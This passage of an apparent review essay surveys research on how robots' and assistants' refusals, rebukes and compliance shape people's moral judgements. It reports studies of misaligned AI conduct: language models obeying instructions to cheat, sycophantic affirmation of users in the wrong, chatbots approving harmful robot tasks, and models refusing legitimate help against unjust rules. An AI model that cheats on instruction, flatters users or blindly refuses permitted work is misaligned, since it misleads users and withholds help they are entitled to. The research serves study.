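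However, people thought all of the requests were wrong. Even the requests with the empty cup averaged 4.7 on a scale from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (very wrong). The experiment therefore can't show what people would want if a request were barely wrong, such as a request to move a colleague's chair that was too heavy for the robot.

People who preferred the moral reason alone often said the robot's abilities were irrelevant. One said its ability to throw things "should not be the decisive factor" in whether it throws liquid on people. Some who wanted both reasons thought the robot should explain itself fully. Others hoped that a person who learned the act was impossible would stop asking.

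These results fit the argument that a capacity excuse implies acceptance of the act, but they don't confirm it. People may have rejected the excuse for other reasons. They already knew what the robot could do, so the excuse added nothing new. The excuse was also strange in some videos, where the robot declined to push the cup because it had a 10% chance of missing. To test the argument, researchers would need to ask people who had heard only the excuse whether the robot thought the act was wrong.

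In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to read ten short stories in which somebody gives a robot a risky order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate that is over its weight limit. The robot obeys, refuses while expressing worry about the harm it could do, or refuses while offering a safer alternative, such as fetching a trolley. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's trust in the robot averaged 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it expressed worry and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

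People evidently trusted the robot more when it refused to do something dangerous. But the stories didn't include a plain refusal, so the concern and the alternative may have added nothing. Most of the danger was also physical, and people may judge a robot that won't lift an unsafe load differently from one that won't help them cheat.

Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build a simulated world in which software learns when to obey, refuse or ask for clarification. Formulas determine how much the simulated people trust the robot. Since the human participants never rated a clarification request, the simulation can't provide evidence of how people react to one.

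### Gender and replies to sexist abuse

People's preferences about refusals also depend on who is refusing whom. Pepper's voice and shape struck Jackson and Williams as implicitly feminine, so they repeated the Battleship experiment with a robot that seemed either male or female, and with either a man or a woman making the requests. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, describe the results from 118 Americans:

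- Men liked the male robot more after it gave a strong refusal, but liked the female robot less after it did the same.
- The robot seemed too polite when it refused a man. If he had asked about the wallet, it also seemed not harsh enough.
- Participants found the robot less harsh when its apparent gender matched their own.

Jackson and colleagues expected people to react worse when a robot refused a man, because masculinity is associated with power, but they found the opposite. The study compared two genders each for the robot, the person making the request and the participant, so each of the eight combinations had only about 15 people. These complicated results from small groups need to be replicated before anyone designs a robot based on them.

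Even if the results hold up, a designer shouldn't simply give people what they prefer. A female robot that refused more meekly might annoy fewer men, but it would also confirm the stereotype that women should be deferential. Hanson and colleagues cite this experiment when they warn that matching people's expectations of politeness can reinforce sexism.

Katie Winkle and her colleagues studied robots that defy gender norms. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (2021), a female robot encourages girls to study robotics and calls out sexist abuse in a classroom. Digital assistants at the time typically refused to engage with such abuse. According to a UNESCO report that inspired the research, female assistants that can't respond adequately to abuse spread the idea that women tolerate poor treatment. This is a worry about tacit endorsement,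 but here people might draw conclusions about women as well as the robot.

Winkle and colleagues report that girls came to see the robot as more credible, and that gender bias among boys fell. The fall in bias is notable because most research on refusals doesn't measure people's attitudes to anything except the robot. But the robot also spoke in favour of girls studying robotics, so the boys may have responded to that message as well as to how it handled the abuse.

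A follow-up, *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* (2022), compared three robot behaviours in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Breaking gender norms made the robot more credible in all three countries, regardless of participants' gender or initial bias. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that men liked a female robot less after a strong refusal, since people can find someone credible without liking them. People may also feel that an insult deserves a sharper answer than a request for a hint.

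### Whether the wording changes what people think is wrong

Apart from the classroom study's measure of gender bias, the main results of these experiments show which replies people prefer. People may prefer a reply that neither strengthens a norm nor stops anyone from breaking it. Even the effectiveness ratings are only predictions by people who watched or heard a reply. But participants in two of the research projects also answered questions about the wrongful act itself, and those answers deserve more attention than they have had.

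In the Battleship experiment, Jackson and colleagues asked participants to rate how permissible it would be for Pepper to comply. They had expected the rebuke to lower these ratings, but the ratings depended on the request and not on Pepper's reply. The data were about five times more probable if the reply made no difference than if it did. Jackson and colleagues suggest this is because neither reply implied that Pepper was willing to comply.

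Mott and Williams asked participants in both experiments how wrong Riley's request was, mainly to check that the four requests differed in severity. Since people answered after hearing the robot's reply, their ratings also show whether the reply affected their judgement. Online, the average rating was 5.24 out of 7 after the blunt reply, 5.13 after the familiar one, 5.10 after the formal one and 4.97 after the vague one. The rating after the vague reply was the lowest, but it was only about a quarter of a point below the highest, and the data favoured no effect of the reply by about 17 to 1. The in-person data favoured no effect by about 12 to 1.

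This contrasts with the cash-box experiment, in which people found theft more permissible after Pepper asked which box to steal than after it refused. The most likely explanation is that Pepper's question implied the theft was an ordinary task, while even the vague reply to Riley implied the request was surprising. If so, a robot can weaken a norm by seeming willing to break it, but probably doesn't do much harm by objecting too gently. The comparison isn't exact, because people in the cash-box experiment judged what it was permissible for the robot to do, whereas Mott and Williams asked about the person's request. People in the Battleship and in-person experiments also rated the same requests several times, and may have repeated their earlier answers.

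The distinction matters for how designers should weigh tact against honesty. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, offer a simple model in which the value of a reply is its moral benefit minus its social cost:

- The moral benefit is how much closer the reply brings everyone present to a correct view of how serious the violation is.
- The social cost is the face threat of the reply, multiplied by how much the violator cares about the opinion of each person present, and added up over all of them.

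Suppose that throwing out a colleague's notebook has a true severity of 6 out of 10. The employee who asks the robot to do it thinks the severity is 3, and the person at the next desk thinks it is 5. A reply that conveys a severity of 6 corrects the employee by 3 points and the neighbour by 1, for a moral benefit of 4. If each person's opinion has a weight of 0.5, the model gives the following results, with invented figures for the replies:

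| Reply | Severity it conveys | Face threat | Moral benefit | Social cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Formal | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The formal reply works best because it corrects half of the error with little social downside. The vague reply does harm because both people then consider the act less serious than they did before. Williams and others have raised the same worry about weak responses to sexism.

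But the model assumes that people adopt whatever severity the reply conveys, and the ratings of Riley's requests suggest that people hardly change their minds. If nobody changes their mind, every reply has a moral benefit of zero, and the model selects whichever one threatens face the least. A firm refusal would then need another justification, such as making clear that the robot won't comply.

Wen and Williams call their model naive and point out that face threat can do good. Seeing the violator called out may make a victim feel better, and people may remember a harsh reply longer. But some victims would rather speak for themselves than have a robot do it.

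None of these experiments tested whether a refusal changes what the person does next. A student could still open the wallet after Pepper's rebuke, and Riley could look for Sam's payment code without the robot's help. An experimenter could test this by leaving the room and recording whether people go ahead with the wrongful act more often after one reply than after another.

If people did hold back, they might only be afraid that the robot would report them. About 20 of the 200 online participants raised concerns, without being asked about privacy, about what data the robot collected and who would see it. One wondered whether it would tell Sam, and another thought that people would ask for fewer wrong things if they knew it was recording them. Wen and Williams warn against turning robots that object to wrongdoing into surveillance machines.

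## Interviews and judgement studies on what people expect of robots

In the experiments on refusals, the robot always said something, and participants mostly judged how well it expressed its objection. Mott and Williams (2023) instead asked what people think a robot's objection is for and whether a robot should be the one to object. They surveyed 40 people online, aged 19 to 64, about sexist remarks at work.

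Mott and Williams asked participants to imagine their first day as the "Robot Behavior Designer" for a small team of people and robots. Participants first described when they would criticise their own teammates. Then they watched a video in which the robot Pepper asks a colleague called Lucas about a project and he answers with a sexist comment. Pepper could apologise, attack Lucas or argue with him, and participants explained which reply was best and which was worst. They also suggested improvements to storyboards in which robots reacted far too harshly or far too softly to statements taken from sexist tweets. After consulting their ethics board, Mott and Williams left out statements with slurs, threats or references to violence, so the answers may not apply to the worst abuse.

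### What people wanted the reply to achieve

Participants largely agreed that a good reply should teach the person who made the remark. They disliked attacks because they thought an insulted person stops listening. A few made an exception for people who could not be taught. One woman thought an attack would put Lucas "in his place" and let the team get on with its work.

Participants' complaints about the apology relate more closely to the worry about tacit endorsement. A 19-year-old woman wrote that the apology "makes it seem like their statement is correct". A 31-year-old man thought it would signal to the women on the team that "the sexist comment was acceptable". A 28-year-old woman wanted robots to stand up for everyone in the room, so that the group would not gradually become unkind to women.

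The first two comments are about what the apology implies. The third is a prediction of moral influence, but on other people. The participants had seen the apology and still thought the remark was sexist, so the apology evidently hadn't persuaded them otherwise. A weak reply might still be harmful, because people whose task is to find fault with a reply are probably harder to influence than people who overhear it at work.

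An apology also differs from silence, because a robot that says it feels terrible after an insult accepts some of the blame, and a silent robot would not. Several participants objected to the robot accepting any blame.

### Whose job it is to object

Participants disagreed about who should correct others. Some thought it was everybody's job, and one wrote that robots on a team "need to correct their team members". Others thought only leaders should criticize. A 44-year-old woman, who felt that negativity breeds dissatisfaction, wanted the robots to stick to the task. A 61-year-old woman thought a robot should be able to calm a situation, but should also remind people that it isn't human.

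One 28-year-old man held people and robots to different standards. He wrote that a person ignoring a problem at work is "just as bad as the mistake itself". But he thought nobody who had paid for a robot would want it "to challenge your thoughts and beliefs". He would presumably condemn a colleague who let a sexist remark pass, but not a robot that did the same.

Mott and Williams conclude that people who expect a robot to take part in a team's culture expect it to follow their own rules about who may criticise whom. They suggest that a robot in a classroom should perhaps leave rebukes to the teacher, while one in an airport, where people are mostly strangers, may need to respond itself. Mott (2024) writes in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* that people might prefer a human to object because they expect to have more power over a robot than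 over a person in the same role.

Mott and Williams don't say how many participants took each side, so their survey shows that both views exist and how people argue for them, but not how common either is. They also couldn't ask anyone to elaborate, because they collected written answers.

### Blaming Robovie for a lost prize

People who blame a robot for wronging them are treating its behaviour as its own, at least in part. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, tested whether people do this when they have something to lose. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with the humanoid robot Robovie, controlled by a hidden operator. At the end they played a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for finding seven items in two minutes. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie, which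 kept the score, told each student that they had found only five items and would not get the money. No experimenter was in the room. Some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to a University of Washington press release, *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

In 50-minute interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie at least partly accountable. They held it less accountable than a human who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change. With only 40 students, the true share could easily be between 50% and 80%.

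The comparisons are also uneven. The students had argued with Robovie but only imagined the human and the vending machine. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013) explain in *Coding Manual for the Study* that they chose a harm a vending machine could cause, the loss of some change. That matters less than losing $20, which may partly explain why the students judged the machine less harshly.

Still, these students believed they had lost real money, so their answers deserve more weight than opinions about a storyboard. Most of them might also hold an office robot accountable for helping to throw out a colleague's notebook. The other 35% would be more likely to blame whoever built or installed it, and to attribute any approval to those people too. But Robovie announced a false score, so the study can't show whether people would blame a robot for failing to say something.

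### Blame for doing nothing

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues published two online experiments, with 316 people in total, that compared blame for acting with blame for not acting in a moral dilemma. A repairman or a robot could divert a runaway rail car, killing one person and saving five. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) summarise the results in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*. People blamed the human more than the robot for diverting the car, and the robot more than the human for leaving it alone. However, they blamed both of them more for diverting it than for doing nothing. Doing nothing therefore reduced blame less for the robot than for the human, but this doesn't mean that people would rather a robot always stepped in.

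Later studies, including one in Japan, again found that people blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing, but often blamed the two similarly for acting. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for inaction than for action, but blamed humanoid robots, humans and AI systems without bodies more for action. Pepper and Nao are humanoid, so people may not blame them more for inaction than for action.

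*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, using a rescue dilemma that had no option of doing nothing. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident. This makes one possible explanation less likely, namely that people simply want robots to save as many lives as they can.

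The difference between robots and humans may also be limited to certain dilemmas. Three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, for both humans and machines. In the third study, people who blamed one agent more blamed the other less. If this also happens with wrongful requests, a robot's compliance might lead people who blame the robot to judge the person who asked less harshly.

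All these ratings depend on how researchers word the story. In seven experiments, *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* found that when a story described a robot as if it had a mind, people held it more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones. The pattern reversed when the story left out that language and the question about responsibility was clearer.

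### Why inaction is different from failing to refuse

The dilemmas don't show that people would also blame a robot for failing to refuse a wrongful request. Both are omissions, but a robot that does nothing in the dilemma fails to rescue someone rather than failing to object.

Suppose the repairman orders a robot to divert the rail car, and it replies, "I won't, because that would kill someone." The robot has refused clearly, but Malle's finding would predict that people blame it more than they would blame a human who made the same choice. The finding would not predict this extra blame for a robot that diverted the car without a word.

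In the dilemma, a duty to save people also conflicts with a rule against killing, so the robot does something objectionable either way. When an employee asks a robot to throw out a colleague's notebook, no competing duty excuses the robot for complying. People in the dilemma studies were also judging a decision about who lives, not what the robot's behaviour implied about its attitude.

People can see a robot's inaction as a choice and blame the robot for it, and this finding does carry over from the dilemmas. But in the dilemmas people are told that the robot had a decision to make, while someone who sees an office robot do nothing has to guess whether it noticed anything.

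### Blame for bad advice

Starr and colleagues made the dilemma more like a conversation by having the robot give advice. In their story, a repairman in a coal mine can switch a runaway train onto a side rail, which would kill one miner and save four. He asks his assistant, either a human or a "state-of-the-art robot", for an opinion. The researchers wanted to know whether a robot should recommend switching the train, which people expect robots themselves to do, or leaving it alone, which people blame humans less for doing.

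They recruited 555 people, each of whom read one version and rated from 0 to 10 how much blame the assistant deserved for its advice:

| Advice | Human assistant | Robot assistant | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the train | 3.30 | 4.16 | 0.7 |
| Don't switch the train | 3.39 | 5.26 | 69.8 |

The robot got clearly more blame than the human for advising against the switch, but the evidence on whether blame differed for the opposite advice was inconclusive. This looks like the pattern in the earlier dilemmas. However, a direct test of whether the advice affected the gap in blame between robot and human was also inconclusive, and slightly favoured no effect (a Bayes factor of 0.44).

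A bigger problem is that the table leaves out people who wrote that a robot cannot meaningfully be blamed. They made up 38.9% of the 370 people who read about a robot, and Starr and colleagues excluded them, as researchers had done in earlier dilemma studies. After further exclusions, only 71 to 77 people remained in each of the four groups. If those who rejected the idea had been counted as giving the robot no blame, and were split evenly between the two kinds of advice, the robot's average blame ratings would have been about 2.1 and 2.7, both lower than the human's. The finding that robots get more blame for their advice therefore holds only among people who think robots can be blamed.

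People trusted both assistants more when they recommended the switch, with an average of 4.66 against 3.92 on a scale from 0 to 7. So the advice that suits a robot is apparently the same as the advice that suits a human. People trusted the robot's morals less than the human's (3.66 against 4.55), although they found the two about equally capable overall. This is a reason to doubt that a robot's moral opinion counts for as much as a person's. But trust in an adviser is only a rough guide to influence, and the study did not compare people's views of the switch before and after they read the advice.

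### What a silent robot would tell people

None of these studies showed people a robot that ignored a wrong. Pepper always answered Lucas, Robovie announced a score, and the robot in the coal mine gave an opinion even when it recommended doing nothing. Mott writes that the "non-reaction" of ignoring a violation can support or damage people's dignity, but the survey Mott cites for this tested only spoken replies.

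People's expectations still matter for tacit endorsement, because silence is informative only where an objection was expected. The odds rule for Bayes factors can make this exact. Suppose somebody hears a sexist remark, sees the robot say nothing, and wonders whether it approves. Assume that a robot that approved would certainly stay silent, and that one that disapproved would object with probability *q*. The Bayes factor in favour of approval is then

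1 / (1 − *q*)

Two people at the meeting could draw very different conclusions from the same silence, depending on how likely they thought a disapproving robot was to object. If an observer is 90% sure that a disapproving robot would have spoken up, the Bayes factor is 10, and an observer who started at even odds becomes 91% confident that the robot approves. If the observer thinks there was only a 10% chance of an objection, the factor is about 1.1, and their confidence rises from 50% to 53%.

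The formula uses what people think a robot *would* do, while Mott and Williams mainly asked what it *should* do. Someone may want robots to call out sexism but know that most can't. Mott reports that some people who watched Riley's robot online wondered whether it could handle a sexual comment about somebody. A person with that doubt would learn little about the robot's attitude from its silence, but might still blame the manufacturer for the silence.

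Adding one more ending to Mott and Williams's video would be enough to test this. After Lucas's remark, Pepper could keep talking about the project without reacting. Before watching, participants would say how likely they thought Pepper was to object to sexism. Afterwards, they would say whether they thought Pepper approved of the remark and how bad they found it. If the reasoning about silence is right, those who most expected an objection should be the most likely to infer approval, though their own ratings of the remark might not change.

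## Evidence from language-model assistants and the robots they drive

People wrote the moral rules by hand for the robots that Jackson and Williams worked on. General-purpose language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can now control robots. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes SayCan, a method in which a robot has a fixed list of actions, such as going to the table or putting down an apple, and a language model estimates how likely each action is to help with a person's request. The estimate doesn't measure whether the action is permissible. Unless designers add a separate check, whether such a robot refuses to bin a colleague's notebook depends largely on which requests the model has learned to refuse.

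Research on chatbots and other assistants is therefore relevant to robots, but it leaves out the effect of a robot's physical presence, which in one experiment made people more willing to throw away books when asked. Chatbot conversations are also usually private, so colleagues don't overhear them. But people tell chatbots about their own lives at length, which could make them easier to influence than someone who hears a robot ask one question.

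### Playful replies to harassment

Before language models were common, people were making sexual remarks to their voice assistants, so companies had to decide how a machine should respond to wrongdoing. A journalist spent weeks testing four of these assistants for an article published in February 2017. According to Quartz's *Amazon’s Alexa is now a feminist*, Amazon's Alexa answered "you're a bitch" with "well, thanks for the feedback", and "you're hot" with "that's nice of you to say". Apple's Siri answered "you're a bitch" with "I'd blush if I could". It gave that reply from 2011 to April 2019, according to HuffPost UK's *People Are Asking Alexa Depressingly Sexist Questions*.

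UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, used Siri's line as the title of a 2019 report. In it, UNESCO criticised the replies and also said that assistants which obey commands whatever the tone reinforce the bias that women are "subservient and tolerant of poor treatment" (quoted in PinkNews' *Siri and Alexa reinforce gender biases, says UN*, 2019).

The replies are well documented, but they can't show that anybody's view of women changed. Some people who insult a smart speaker presumably thought little of women already. To show that the replies affect people's views, researchers would need to compare people who heard a playful reply with people who heard a firm one.

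Siri's playful reply, however, makes sense only as an answer to a personal remark, and somebody at Apple must have written or approved it. A listener could reasonably conclude that the company found such insults funny, or at least harmless.

Apple later changed Siri's reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", and Alexa began to say, "I'm not sure what outcome you expect." Gendered Innovations, a project at Stanford University, points out that the assistants still don't say no or call the remarks inappropriate. The new replies resemble a capacity excuse, because the assistant no longer plays along but claims not to understand. UNESCO had recommended replies such as "no" or "that is not appropriate", according to The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias*. The best support for this advice comes from a robot rather than a voice assistant. Boys' gender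 bias fell after Winkle's classroom robot called out sexist abuse.

### Giving a machine a vague goal

In the experiments on cheating near a physical robot, participants who lied did so themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what happens when people can have a machine lie for them. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In one, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest gave instructions to a machine that reported for them.

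| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were about as honest as the people who had no choice.

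Köbis and colleagues explain this by moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Somebody who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out a lie, as they would by writing "if the roll is 1, report 6". There is no honest way to earn more in this game, so anyone who thought about it would know what the dial did, but the dial made it easier not to think about it.

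This is evidence that vague delegation makes cheating easier, but not that people inferred approval from the machine. It was a simple program that did nothing until they had given their instructions, so they had no reply to interpret.

Participants might have inferred the researchers' approval from the dial itself, since offering "maximize profit" as a setting may suggest that it is an acceptable choice. In *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the research, Köbis says that people are less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". This could be because people took the label as permission or because they disliked choosing something called cheating, so it doesn't help to decide between the explanations.

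In later experiments with language models, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die game in ordinary language, for both human and machine agents. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for at least some cheating. This is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below the figure for the dial. It is also the more relevant figure for a robot that people talk to. Participants didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. They did ask for slightly more in a tax game where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, wanting machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans 85.0%.

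The agents themselves differed much more. When the instructions called for as much cheating as possible, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models obeyed about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

The most effective remedy was to end the user's message with an explicit ban on misreporting. General reminders about fairness worked less well. But a user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, and a designer can't write one for every possible wrong. Designers of robots with handwritten rules face the same problem.

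### Telling people they were right

A model that obeys an order to cheat hasn't said that cheating is fine, but other research concerns assistants that openly tell people they behaved well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common this is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

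Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to see how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their actions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

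| Experiment | People | Effect of affirmation on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in two styles | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, replies labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between the average ratings of people who received affirmation and people who received criticism. They are good evidence that what an assistant says can change people's moral judgement of their own behaviour. As in the cash-box experiment, people who faced the same imagined dispute received different replies, so the dispute can't explain the differences in ratings. These experiments also had about 30 times as many participants as the cash-box one.

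However, they share one of its weaknesses. Nobody rated a dispute without a reply, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from affirmation making people more sure of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In the live chats, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it would have criticised even people who had done nothing wrong.

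Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral comparison partly because people often interpreted "neutral" replies as implicitly affirming. This is the closest that research on language models comes to showing tacit endorsement. In their 2025 preprint, they give the example of a user who says what they think about a situation and asks what to do. If the model offers suggestions without questioning the user's view, it may seem to accept that view. Similarly, a robot that asks "The red one or the green one?" may seem to accept the request it is clarifying.

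But implicit affirmation is hard to identify. The language model that sorted replies for the preprint agreed well with human annotators about which replies openly affirmed or rejected the user's actions. It could not reliably tell implicit affirmation from neutrality. A designer who tries to write a neutral reply therefore can't be sure how people will take it.

In the experiment with labels, participants read the same replies, but half were told that a person had written them and half that an AI had. Those told it was a person trusted the writer more and rated the advice as better. But neither the label nor, in the first experiment, a warm, humanlike style made a significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This suggests that a machine doesn't need to seem human to affect people's judgement. Perceived agency may still matter,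 because people may see even an AI that writes plainly as an agent.

Affirmation had more effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, as one would expect if the adviser had expert power. But the researchers didn't randomly assign perceived objectivity, so other differences between participants could explain the result.

The experiments measured people's intentions, not their actions. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Participants knew that nobody would receive the message, so it is only a rough guide to how they would behave with a real friend or relative.

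People also rated the affirming replies as better and were more willing to use the assistant again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore make them more affirming without meaning to. An office robot running such a model might tell an employee that throwing out the notebook was understandable.

### Harmful tasks for a robot

Azeem and colleagues tested whether language models would approve harmful tasks for a robot. They told four chatbots, all available in December 2023, that a model was controlling a robot that had arms and a camera and could talk to people. The chatbots then rated 31 harmful tasks, along with ordinary ones such as making coffee, as acceptable or unacceptable.

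HuggingChat accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only one that all four chatbots accepted was moving a disabled person's mobility aid out of reach without permission. Azeem and colleagues quote a saying among wheelchair users that breaking somebody's wheelchair is like breaking their legs.

Whether the chatbots accepted a task depended heavily on its wording. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted a task that involved photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. Pepper's handwritten rule against stealing was also too dependent on wording.

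Sometimes the wording isn't enough to tell whether a task is wrong. One task was for the robot to deliver a photo to someone, tell them everything would be safe if they put $200 in its hand, and then come back. Azeem and colleagues meant this as blackmail, but they acknowledge that it could be an ordinary sale in an art gallery.

The chatbots also made fewer mistakes when prompted to consider whether each task was acceptable as well as how difficult it was. They wrongly approved or rejected about an eighth of the tasks, compared with about a fifth when prompted to consider only difficulty. This fits the idea behind Jackson and Williams's repair. But Azeem and colleagues ran each version of the prompt only once per chatbot, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

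No robot carried out any of these tasks. A chatbot that rates a task acceptable in a table might still refuse it in conversation, and other software might stop the robot. Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would with a critical aircraft part. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to put a model in a robot, but it doesn't show how often a robot would comply. The chatbots tested are also about three years old. Since nobody watched a robot accept a task, the tests can't show whether bystanders would infer approval or find the act more permissible.

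Unlike a chatbot without a face, a robot can signal an attitude through its expression even when nobody has asked it for anything. In another test, Azeem and colleagues had language models choose the expression a robot should show to different people. Mistral 7B, a small model, chose disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people, and fear for Arab people. Someone who saw the robot grimace at a visitor could reasonably take this as contempt, even if the robot said nothing.

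### Refusals that support a bad rule

Assistants and robots can refuse too readily as well as comply too readily. If compliance can signal approval of a violation, refusal can signal approval of a bad rule. Suppose an office forbids its cleaners to sit in the staff kitchen. A cleaner asks the robot to bring a chair, and it replies, "Cleaners aren't allowed to sit here." Anyone who overhears might conclude that the robot, or the employer, sees nothing wrong with the rule.

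In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied how often language models refuse to help users get round rules. They used a language model to write 1,290 such requests. In most, there was a good reason not to obey the rule: the authority behind it was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user's situation justified an exception. One request came from a journalist censored by an authoritarian government. The remaining requests, included for comparison, involved fair rules that were properly applied.

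Overall, 18 model versions from seven families failed to help with 75.4% of the requests where there was a good reason to break the rule, and with about 96% of the requests to get round fair rules. So they did distinguish between good and bad rules, but not by much. The danger of the information didn't fully explain this, because the models still failed to help with 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for independently dangerous knowledge.

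Pattison and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it offered sympathy, general information or a suggestion to use legal channels, as long as the user still couldn't do what they had asked about. Telling the cleaner how to challenge the kitchen rule would therefore count as a refusal, but nobody would think that the robot approved of the rule.

The reason a model gives therefore matters as much as whether it helps. The automated judge found reasoning about whether the rule deserved obedience in 56.5% of the refusals. The true share is probably lower, because the judge tended to find more of this reasoning than human reviewers did. Some of these refusals may have made clear that the rule was questionable. A refusal that cites the rule as if that settled the matter is more likely to suggest approval.

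Pattison and colleagues tested only the models and didn't ask people what they inferred from the refusals. The idea that a refusal makes a bad rule seem more legitimate is therefore still a hypothesis. Cheng's experiments make it plausible that the wording of a reply could have such an effect, but they concerned people's own past behaviour, not rules imposed by others.

Making models more compliant in general wouldn't solve the problem. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of requests to get around bad rules, the highest share of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to get around fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with no more than 10.8% of requests involving bad rules. Pattison and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models were the best at considering whether a rule was legitimate, but no model helped with most requests to get around bad rules while reliably upholding fair ones.
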